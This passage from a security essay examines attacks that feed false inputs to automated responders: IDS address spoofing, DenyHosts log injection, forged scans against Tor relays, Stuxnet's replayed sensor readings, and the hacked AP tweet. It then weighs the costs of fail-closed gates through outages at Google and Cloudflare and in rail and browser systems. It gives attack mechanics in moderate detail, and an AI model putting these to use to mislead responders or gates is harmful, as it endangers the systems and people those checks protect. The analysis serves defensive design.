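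An attacker might exploit the delay without forging anything. When the researchers flooded the network with about 17,000 messages a second, the average decision time rose to 0.54 seconds in seven trials. The slowest decision took 0.656 seconds, just over the 0.6545 seconds available in the tightest case. If an approval took that long in that case, an ambulance with valid credentials would lose its green light. The researchers did not try to block an ambulance this way, and seven trials are too few to measure the slowdown precisely.

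The test also could not show that the gate would restrain a compromised roadside computer, because the program that checks the computer runs on it. An intruder who controlled the computer could ignore a failed check and turn the signal green. Nikou and colleagues suggest moving the checking program to a separate machine, or having the signal's own controller obtain the result independently.

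## Incidents in which false inputs drove automated action

Attackers have also fed false inputs to deployed systems. The evidence that these inputs triggered automatic actions, and that those actions caused harm, is stronger in some cases than in others.

| Case | False input | Who could produce it | Automatic response | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged source addresses, 1998 | Sender's address on network traffic | Almost anyone who could send traffic | Blocking the address | An argument, not an incident |
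| Planted log text, 2007 | Text quoted in a server's log | Anyone who could connect to the server | Blocking one address, or all of them | A demonstration |
| Complaints against Tor, 2024 | Sender's address on network traffic | Someone able to send forged traffic | Complaints to hosting companies | A few servers went offline |
| Stuxnet, from 2007 | Pressure and speed readings | Someone who had infected the plant's controllers | Protective valves stay shut | Damage likely but unconfirmed |
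| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | A news report | Someone who controlled the agency's account | Selling shares and changing offers | Prices fell briefly, but who sold first is unclear |

### Blocking an address the attacker chose

Some intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for attacks, can also respond by breaking off a connection or telling a router to drop all traffic from the attacker's address. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, pointed out that the sender of a packet writes the source address on it. An attacker can therefore send something that looks like an attack under another machine's address, and the system will block that machine. If the address belongs to the servers that look up website names, the block cuts the organization using the system off from much of the internet.

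Replies go to the address on the packet, so the forger usually can't see them, but many attacks don't need a reply. A TCP connection, which carries web pages and remote logins, normally does. The receiving machine sends a number to the claimed address, and the sender has to acknowledge it. A detection system that waits for this handshake has some evidence that the sender can receive traffic at that address. Ptacek and Newsham warned that attackers can also exploit mistakes in how a system tracks handshakes. They concluded that some types of attack "may never be a legitimate basis for deployment of countermeasures".

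The harm depends on what the system is allowed to do. One that only breaks off suspicious connections can disrupt a few legitimate ones, while one that changes router filters can cut off whole sites. Forged attacks can also fill the router's limited space for filters, leaving no room to block a real attacker. Ptacek and Newsham base their case against automatic blocking on how the systems work. Their tests of commercial detection systems in the same work measured only whether the systems interpreted traffic correctly.

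DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts read a server's login records and block addresses with repeated failures. *Log injection* (Cid, 2007) showed how an attacker could choose which address was blocked by planting text in those records. A remote-login server that receives an invalid greeting logs an error quoting it. Cid sent a greeting worded like one of the server's own messages about a refused login, with an address of his choice in it. DenyHosts looked for that wording anywhere in the line, so it mistook the quotation for a real refusal and blocked the address after five repetitions, the default limit.

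Cid then replaced the address with the word "all". DenyHosts copied the word into the server's block list, where it means every address, and the server refused remote logins from everyone. According to Cid's announcement, this also bypassed the list of exempt addresses.

The attacker needed no account. The log accurately recorded what the server had received, so a signature on it would have been valid. DenyHosts failed because it did not distinguish text the server wrote from text the attacker supplied. Cid's fix was to accept the message only at the end of a line, which excludes the attacker's copy because the server adds the real address after it. A separate check could also have rejected any entry that was not a single address. That would have stopped "all", but not a well-formed address belonging to an uninvolved machine.

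Developers fixed Fail2ban and BlockHosts, and Grant's bug report, *CVE-2007-4323*, records fixes for DenyHosts in three versions of Linux. Earlier repairs had corrected one pattern at a time and left others open. In a reply on the Full Disclosure mailing list, Ormandy (2007) wrote that he had discussed several such attacks the year before and had told the developers that there were undoubtedly more. Cid, who disclosed that he wrote a competing tool, described tests on his own machines but no attack on a real target.

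### Complaints that shut down Tor relays

In October 2024, an attacker used forged addresses to harm Tor, a network that protects its users' anonymity by passing their traffic through volunteers' servers, called relays. The attacker sent connection requests that falsely listed the relays' addresses as the sender. The relays therefore appeared to be scanning the receiving machines for open services, which intruders often do before a break-in. Automated systems then sent abuse complaints to the companies that host the relays.

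*Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024) reports that the attack took a few relays offline temporarily and had no effect on Tor's users. Some operators had to get suspended accounts reinstated. The complaints began on 20 October, and the Tor Project's helpers traced and shut down the source on 7 November. One operator replied to the post that they had seen forged traffic reach a relay started after that date, so the attack may have continued on a smaller scale.

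The complaints were automatic, but gus does not say whether people or software suspended the relays. Another operator wrote that one hosting company had closed a relay directly, while a second had asked questions first.

The same attacker had triggered the many complaints, though their number could have made them look like independent confirmation. According to gus, much of the reporting came from a single organisation.

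Ptacek and Newsham's handshake condition would have caught this attack, because a request to open a connection is only the first step of a handshake and does not show who sent it. The hosting companies probably also had their own traffic records to check against. The forged requests entered the internet somewhere else, so the relay's outgoing traffic would have contained no scan. The relay would instead have received replies to requests it had never made. One operator counted 431 and 66 such packets at two relays, and none at machines that had never run a relay.

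### Normal readings from a plant under attack

Stuxnet is malware built to damage the gas centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. Only the earlier of its two attacks replayed recorded readings.

The earlier attack was designed to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, found that a version with this attack existed by November 2007. It spread through the project files that engineers use to program a plant's controllers, the industrial computers that operate its valves. One controller managed up to 984 centrifuges. The attack worked roughly as follows:

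1. The malware waited, for about 30 days in some cases, until the plant was running steadily. Among other conditions, certain valves had to stay in the same position for 300 consecutive snapshots.
2. It recorded the sensor readings. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, puts the length of the recording at 21 seconds.
3. It closed valves on most of the centrifuges and replayed the recording in a loop, both to the plant's control program and to the operators' screens.
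4. It waited up to about two hours for the pressure to change, moved further valves, and then returned to waiting.

The control program kept running during the attack, but its inputs were false and the malware had stopped its commands from reaching the valves. Restoring the true readings alone would not have given the program back control of the valves.

The plant also had separate pressure controllers, each of which opened an exhaust valve when the pressure in its group of centrifuges rose too high. Langner believes, though he is not certain, that the malware changed their calibration, the settings that convert a sensor's electrical signal into a pressure, so that any signal counted as normal pressure. If he is right, the controllers followed their rules correctly and kept the valves shut because of a false input. On FS-7, the equivalent would be an intruder who changes how the sensor counts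 renames, so that 600 of them register as five and the responder never starts.

The later attack, from 2009, sent commands to raise the centrifuges' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it sent commands to slow them almost to a stop and then bring them back up to speed, which took 50 minutes. The malware suspended the control program, so the speeds stored in the controller's memory stopped updating. Any screen that displayed them would have shown the last normal values, without the malware needing to fake a recording. Centrifuges normally run at a constant speed, so an unchanging number would not have looked suspicious.

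Different checks would have caught the two attacks:

| Check | Replayed pressure readings | Outdated speed readings |
|---|---|---|
| Controller signs what it sends to the control room | Passes, because the controller signs false readings | Passes for the same reason |
| The measuring device puts a protected timestamp on each reading | Detects the old recording if the control room sees the timestamps | Detects that the readings have stopped changing with time |
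| Search for exact repetition | Could detect the 21-second loop | Of little use, because the speed is normally constant |
| Measurement that bypasses the controller | Could detect the rising pressure | Could detect the change in speed |

A two-hour attack would repeat a 21-second recording about 340 times. Real pressure readings usually contain small random variations, so the exact repetition could have revealed the replay. A longer recording would have made the repetition harder to find. Langner points out that staff could have noticed the speed attack without relying on the control system, because anyone in the hall without ear protection should have been able to hear 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again.

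The code leaves little doubt about what the attackers intended, but what they achieved is less clear. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Officials told them that up to 10% of the centrifuges could fail in a normal year. With 8,692 installed at the peak, that is up to about 870 a year, so losing 1,000 in a few months would be far more than usual. Iran's president also said that hostile software had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges.

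Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, but they could not confirm that the plant used the kinds of motor power supply that the malware looked for. Badly made centrifuges are another possible cause. Langner adds that outsiders do not know how many controllers were infected.

If Stuxnet broke these centrifuges, the later speed attack is the more likely cause. The first known version with that attack dates from June 2009, a few months before the losses, and the pressure attack was inactive in the later malware. McDonald and colleagues consider it unclear whether the earlier version succeeded. Stuxnet is good evidence that attackers built a replay attack for an industrial plant, but there is no firm evidence that the replay caused damage.

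### A false report from a genuine account

At 13:07:50 New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, falsely tweeted that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama had been injured. Baldauf and Mollner (2016), in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, tracked the price of a fund in Toronto that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The price fell by 0.95% in just over two minutes, then recovered equally quickly after two journalists tweeted, at 13:10:02 and 13:10:06, that someone had hacked the account.

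Prosecutors later charged two alleged members of a hacking group over the hoax, as described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*. The charges concern the intrusion and the false report, not the market's behaviour.

Trading programs almost certainly took part in the sell-off, but it is uncertain whether they started it. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that it was started by a program that searched news for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". Regulators had not identified the firm behind any such program. Eric Hunsader, who ran a market research firm, took the opposite view (Fortune, 2013). He found that high-frequency trading programs first reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. Most such programs respond to data within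 milliseconds, so he thought that people had sold first and that programs following the market had joined in.

The 15-second delay is evidence against a very fast program reading the tweet directly, but it does not rule out a slower program or one that waited for other accounts to repeat the news. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to identify who placed the first orders and what prompted them.

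Baldauf and Mollner's trading data show more clearly how fast traders behaved after the tweet. The researchers ranked brokers by how quickly their clients had adjusted to price changes that morning. In the first moments after the tweet, a faster broker's standing offers accounted for 11.55 fewer lots per second than a slower broker's, allowing for their usual trading. A lot is usually 100 shares. In the following period, the faster broker's offers accounted for 46.29 more lots per second. This pattern fits traders who quickly cancelled outdated offers and then posted new ones.

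These traders would have behaved in much the same way if they had reacted only to falling prices. The data are also timed only to the second and identify brokers, not their clients, so they cannot show which programs read the tweet. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* likewise concludes that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the algorithms make causal claims difficult. A week later, the head of the US derivatives regulator said the tweet underscored the need to look at regulating automated trading, according to Fox Business' *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack*, but this was not a finding that programs had caused the fall.

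Any program that read the tweet acted on a false report, but any program that followed prices acted on accurate data, because shares really were falling. No check on the price data would have found an error. Responders could pass on mistakes in the same way. If one responder isolates FS-7 because of a forged alert, another that redirects work away from isolated servers will correctly detect that FS-7 is isolated and redirect its work, even though the isolation was a mistake.

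Waiting for a second source would have helped, but checking the tweet's origin would not, because it came from the agency's real account. The first clear correction came 132 seconds after the tweet, and real explosions at the White House would normally have produced many other reports by then. But prices reached their low at about that time, so if the report had been true, a trader who waited for confirmation would have sold after most of the fall. Falling prices were a poor second source, because the tweet itself could have caused them.

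The harm is hard to measure because the market recovered. S&P 500 companies briefly lost $136.5 billion in market value, but an investor who did not trade lost nothing. Someone who sold the Toronto fund at its lowest point and bought it back at the earlier price lost about 1%. Hunsader compared the losses from such events to paper cuts. Baldauf and Mollner estimated that a faster broker gained 79 Canadian cents per second more from its standing offers than a slower one. They valued the shares at 13:10:00, before the corrections, so the estimate excludes any later change in value as prices recovered.

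### Attacks that nobody reports

Stuxnet also shows that a quiet attack can easily go unrecorded. Someone submitted the earlier version to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Researchers recognised it only after the later version, which spread more aggressively, attracted attention in 2010. Langner thinks that without the later version they might never have found the earlier one. McDonald and colleagues write that there are other versions nobody has recovered.

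The plant's unreliable centrifuges also helped to hide the attack. They broke so often that Iran's engineers had built the plant to keep running when some failed, and each new failure had an ordinary explanation. Langner argues that the attackers avoided destroying hundreds of centrifuges at once because an obvious disaster would have led the engineers to the cause.

The other attacks were much harder to miss. The false tweet was public, and the forged scans led to complaints to the victims. The known incidents therefore probably overrepresent noisy attacks relative to those that suppressed a response. If a planted file name leads a responder to ignore ransomware on FS-7, the company will notice the encrypted files, but it may record an ordinary ransomware attack and never find out why the responder did nothing.

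Publicity can also lead to overcounting, because people may blame a well-known piece of malware for centrifuges that were badly made, or trading programs for sales that people started. A count of reported cases could therefore be too low or too high. Even an accurate count would not give a failure rate without the number of times responders received false inputs and handled them correctly, which organisations have little reason to record.

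## What refusing by default has cost in service

The main objection to deny by default is that an attacker can stop something valuable just by making a check fail. Refusals can also do harm when there is no attacker. Two large internet outages in 2025 began when an operator's own systems distributed bad data.

### Stopping trains by radio

Polish trains carry an alarm system called Radio-stop, which applies the emergency brake when the train's radio receives a certain series of tones. Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways* reports that the system had no encryption or authentication and that the equipment needed to trigger it could cost as little as $30. Over a weekend in August 2023, unauthorized people used false signals to stop trains. They stopped at least 20 near Szczecin on the Saturday. Over the whole weekend, the signals stopped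 or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023).

Police arrested two men over three signals sent on the Sunday morning. Notes from Poland (2023) adds that railway staff reportedly heard the Russian national anthem on their radios, but that a cybersecurity website described the incidents as most likely a prank.

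The trains accepted a stop command from anyone, so no check failed. The case still supports the objection because it shows that people will trigger a safe default if doing so is easy. Adding a check would be dangerous while old radios are still in use, because a train that ignores unauthenticated signals would also ignore a genuine alarm from one of them. The railway therefore has to replace the radios first.

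Sources disagree on how much harm a false stop does. TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* reports that the operator, PKP PLK, said the misuse did not affect safety because Radio-stop is separate from the equipment that controls traffic. *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, a statement by Poland's internal security agency (ABW), describes a man who stopped trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year before his arrest in April 2025. The agency says he risked causing a large-scale disaster. A false signal may stop a train in a dangerous place even if it does not affect the traffic controls.

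Manual procedures seem to have limited the delays. PKP PLK's head told Radio Kraków that the dispatcher and driver now check with each other at once whether an alarm is genuine, and that trains move again within minutes if it is not. This is the company's own account. If the reports about the anthem are right, outsiders could also speak over the staff's radios, so the procedure might be open to abuse.

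A technical fix has taken much longer. In January 2025, Poland's infrastructure ministry told parliament that PKP PLK planned to start studying a signal that is harder to imitate (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The old system cannot close until GSM-R, a digital radio network, is running, and the ministry could not give a date for that. Developing Telecoms reported that tests of GSM-R on one main line were due to start in August 2026.

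Digital radio can stop trains too. Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026) reports that a failure of the digital radio system halted trains throughout Germany for about two hours on 23 June 2026. A false tone affects only the trains within range, whereas a fault in a shared network can affect all of them. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* reports that a failure of traffic control systems in Poland in March 2022 cancelled 457 trains and delayed 1,328, far more than the false signals affected in August 2023. Both failures support a common reply to the objection, to limit how much a single refusal can stop.

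US freight trains have a related weakness, CVE-2025-1727, which CISA disclosed on 10 July 2025. A device on the last car reports the train's status to the locomotive by radio and can apply the rear brakes on command. Its messages carry a checksum, which detects transmission errors but does not show who sent the message, because anyone who knows the formula can calculate a valid checksum. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-1727 (GCVE-0-2025-1727)* (2025) lists exploitation of the weakness as "none". The flaw is in the protocol, and Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says no software fix is currently planned.

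Luczak's *CISA Issues EoT, HoT Device Advisory* quotes CISA's warning that an attacker could cause a sudden stop or "induce brake failure". A railway that left the link unauthenticated so that stop commands always get through would therefore be accepting a risk of brake failure as well as delays.

### Blank fields at Google

Every request to Google Cloud passes through a program called Service Control, which checks whether the request is authorised and within the customer's quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page that reproduces Google's incident report, explains how this program failed on 12 June 2025.

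Two weeks earlier, Google had added code for extra quota checks. The code could not handle missing values, but nobody noticed because no policy had used it yet. On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields and crashed, restarted and crashed again. Many requests failed as a result, so Google's gate in effect failed closed without anyone choosing that behaviour.

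Google's staff found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. One of the largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because the restarting programs all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. Google's status page was also down, so customers received no official report for about an hour.

Google promised to redesign Service Control so that it "fails open" and can still serve requests if a check fails. This seems sensible for quotas, since the worst result is probably that some customers exceed their limits for a while. It would be dangerous for authorisation, because an attacker who could crash the check might gain access to other people's data. Google does not say in its report which checks the promise covers.

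Google could also have avoided the outage by having Service Control reject the policy with blank fields and keep the previous one. Requests would then have continued under the old quotas. Denying by default would have protected the service if the rule had applied to the policy update rather than to customers' requests. Google promised to copy such data gradually in future, so that someone can detect a bad policy before it reaches every region.

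### One bad file, two kinds of harm

Cloudflare's network delivers traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One Cloudflare product scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The scoring model reads a file of "features", the request traits it uses to make predictions, and Cloudflare replaces this file every few minutes.

On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused the file to contain duplicate entries. It normally listed about 60 features, and now it exceeded the software's limit of 200. Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy, the program that handles their traffic, to a new one. Cloudflare (2025) describes how the two versions reacted to the same file:

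| | New proxy | Old proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Returned errors | Kept serving traffic, with a bot score of zero for every request |
| Customers affected | Those whose traffic depended on the bot module | Only those whose rules used the bot score |
| Harm | Visitors saw error pages | Rules that block bots also blocked people |

The old proxy did less damage overall. Cloudflare moved two of its own services onto it during the incident, which reduced the errors. But its mistakes were harder to notice, because a site that wrongly blocks visitors may appear to be working normally.

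The old proxy's harm also depended on its arbitrary default score of zero, which happened to mean "probably a bot" and so led customers' rules to block real people. A default at the other end of the scale would have let bots in. Either default would be a made-up fact about the request. It would be safer to report that no score exists and let each customer decide what to do, since the harm from letting a bot in may be very different for a news site and a ticket shop. This applies the earlier decision model to each customer separately.

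The main disruption lasted about three hours, partly because staff suspected an attack. The database alternated between producing good and bad files, so the network recovered and then failed again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs elsewhere, also went down by coincidence. Staff eventually fixed the problem by inserting an earlier version of the file by hand. The incident supports separating missing or malformed evidence from evidence that someone has tampered with. An alarm showing that the proxy had rejected Cloudflare's own file for being too large would have pointed staff to the cause much sooner.

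Cloudflare says in *Code Orange* (2025) that its own access controls slowed the repair by keeping staff from tools they needed. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that had failed.

People who are locked out of a system may work around it. Krebs on Security (2025) published a list of questions for affected organisations, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services, and whether anyone planned to reverse the emergency changes. These questions are not findings, but they point to a harm that the length of an outage does not measure.

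### Keeping the last good version

Cloudflare's second outage, on 5 December 2025, affected about 28% of its web traffic for 25 minutes. Engineers had used an emergency switch to turn off some test rules, which triggered an old bug. Staff had used the switch before, but never on a rule of that type. This time the old proxy failed and the new one did not, so neither version was safer in general.

After its December 5 outage, Cloudflare (2025) promised to replace "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in its critical systems. The company had been trying to protect its customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes urgent security changes of this kind as a trade-off between security and reliability.

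Cloudflare finished its redesign in spring 2026. It says a system that receives an unreadable configuration now keeps the last good one where possible, which it calls "fail stale". If no earlier version is available, each service fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none, and the bot module fails open. Most configuration changes now spread gradually, and automatic monitoring can reverse them. Some services also run as separate copies for different groups of customers, so a faulty change reaches a small share of free customers first.

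The outages strongly support keeping the last good state in use and limiting how far a single change can reach. In November, an older file was available and worked as soon as staff restored it. At Google, the bad policy did so much damage because it reached every region at once. Cloudflare says the new design would have stopped both of its outages, which is plausible, but the claim rests on past incidents rather than a test in a new one.

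Both measures carry risk when there is an attacker. Someone who can corrupt every new file could keep the bot module on an old version while changing their methods to evade that version. A last good state therefore needs an age limit, and the system should raise an alarm whenever it falls back to that state. A gradual rollout also delays protection against a new attack.

### A controller that refused to switch power

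A refusal at a Google data centre in the London region shows why staff need a way to act without the gate. On 20 October 2026, a cable fault cut the centre's only active power feed, A. The other feed, B, still had power, but staff had disconnected it from the building for repairs. The controller that starts the backup generators measured B's voltage upstream of the open breaker, so it registered a healthy supply and did not start them.

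Staff then tried remotely to transfer the building to another supply, but the controller blocked the transfer because of the same voltage reading. A second controller didn't help because it ran identical logic and used the same sensors. The batteries ran out after about seven minutes. Staff switched the supply manually, and power returned 54 minutes after the servers went down. According to Google Cloud (2026), customers had problems for just over six hours.

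The reading was accurate and nobody had tampered with it. The controller's designers had treated voltage on the feed as proof that the building was receiving power, so the controller did not check the breaker. Google has added that check and written a manual procedure that staff should be able to complete before the batteries run out. Staff practise it twice per shift.

The case supports rehearsing manual control, provided the manual route is fast enough. Staff restored the power, but the batteries had been designed to last only about five minutes. Cloudflare drew a similar conclusion from its outages and built backup ways to authorise access to 18 important services. More than 200 people took part in a drill on 7 April 2026. Its December outage suggests that such drills should include unusual cases, because the emergency switch had worked until someone used it on a new type of rule.

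### Browsers that carry on without an answer

Web browsers, by contrast, have usually accepted by default. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed file that links its name to a cryptographic key. If someone steals the key, the issuer can revoke the certificate before it expires. Under a system called OCSP, the browser checks with the issuer whether the certificate is still valid, and the issuer sends a signed answer.

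Many browsers and other programs continue if a certificate revocation check gets no answer, which engineers call soft-fail. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains that an attacker who has stolen a website's key and controls part of the network path can block the check, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate. Feisty Duck calls such a check pointless against an active attacker. Chrome stopped making these checks in 2012.

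Refusing to connect without an answer (hard-fail) would close this gap, but it would also make the issuers' servers a target, because an attacker who overloaded them could make large numbers of websites unreachable. At the start of 2025, the servers of Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, were handling about 340 billion of these requests a month.

Soft-fail also shows the danger of treating missing evidence more leniently than tampered evidence. The attacker can't forge the issuer's signed answer but can block it, which works just as well. The distinction is therefore a poor basis for letting an action through unless the attacker can't block the evidence.

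By 2026, browsers had largely stopped asking during each visit whether a site's certificate had been revoked. Firefox instead keeps a compact list of all revoked certificates on the user's computer and updates it every 12 hours, as described in Mozilla's *CRLite*. From version 142, it no longer sends OCSP queries about certificates that confirm only control of a domain. Chrome also uses a local list, but by Mozilla's count it contained only about 1% of revocations (35,000 out of four million). APNIC still lists Firefox and Safari as making live checks, which conflicts with Mozilla's account of Firefox.

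A local list is another way to keep the last good state. An attacker who blocks the connection to the issuer during a visit gains nothing, because the browser checks the list it already has. To hide a revocation, the attacker would have to start blocking the list's updates before the revocation and keep blocking them. However, Firefox may miss a revocation from the last few hours.

Issuers are also shortening the life of certificates, and Let's Encrypt is cutting it from 90 days to 45. About 15 years ago, Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, proposed certificates that last only a few days. To revoke one, the issuer would stop renewing it. The browser would always refuse an expired certificate, but a six-hour failure at the issuer would disrupt almost no websites, because existing certificates would remain valid. An attacker would have to block renewals for days to take a website offline.

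This design refuses strictly but leaves enough slack to survive an interruption. It suits only facts that change slowly. APNIC doubts that even 45 days is short enough, since attackers can exploit a stolen key within minutes. A company could use the design for its register of critical servers, but not for a report that FS-7's standby is running.

### When every refusal needs a person

Many of these designs send the cases they cannot decide to a person. During recovery at Google, restarting copies of Service Control overloaded a database, and at Cloudflare a backlog of logins overwhelmed the customer dashboard for most of an hour. Google's remedy is to make programs wait for random, increasing intervals before they try again. An engineer with a queue of refused actions needs a similar limit on escalations, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the other replies because none of these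 cases includes a measurement of how many escalations staff could handle.

Refusals could still take up a worrying amount of engineers' time. Agent-Lock refused 6% of valid actions in its test. At that rate, a responder that proposes 200 valid actions a day would have 12 refused, and an engineer who spends ten minutes on each would need two hours. If an attacker made a shared check fail for every action, the engineer would need about 33 hours. Badly written deny rules, like those in Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati's audit, could have much the same effect without an attacker.

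A responder could group refusals by cause, so that one unregistered sensor key produces a single case instead of 200. But grouping helps an attacker if it hides one urgent action among the other 199. Each case should list the blocked actions, starting with the one whose delay could do the most damage. If the isolation of FS-7 is on that list, the engineer can check the server by another route before repairing the key.
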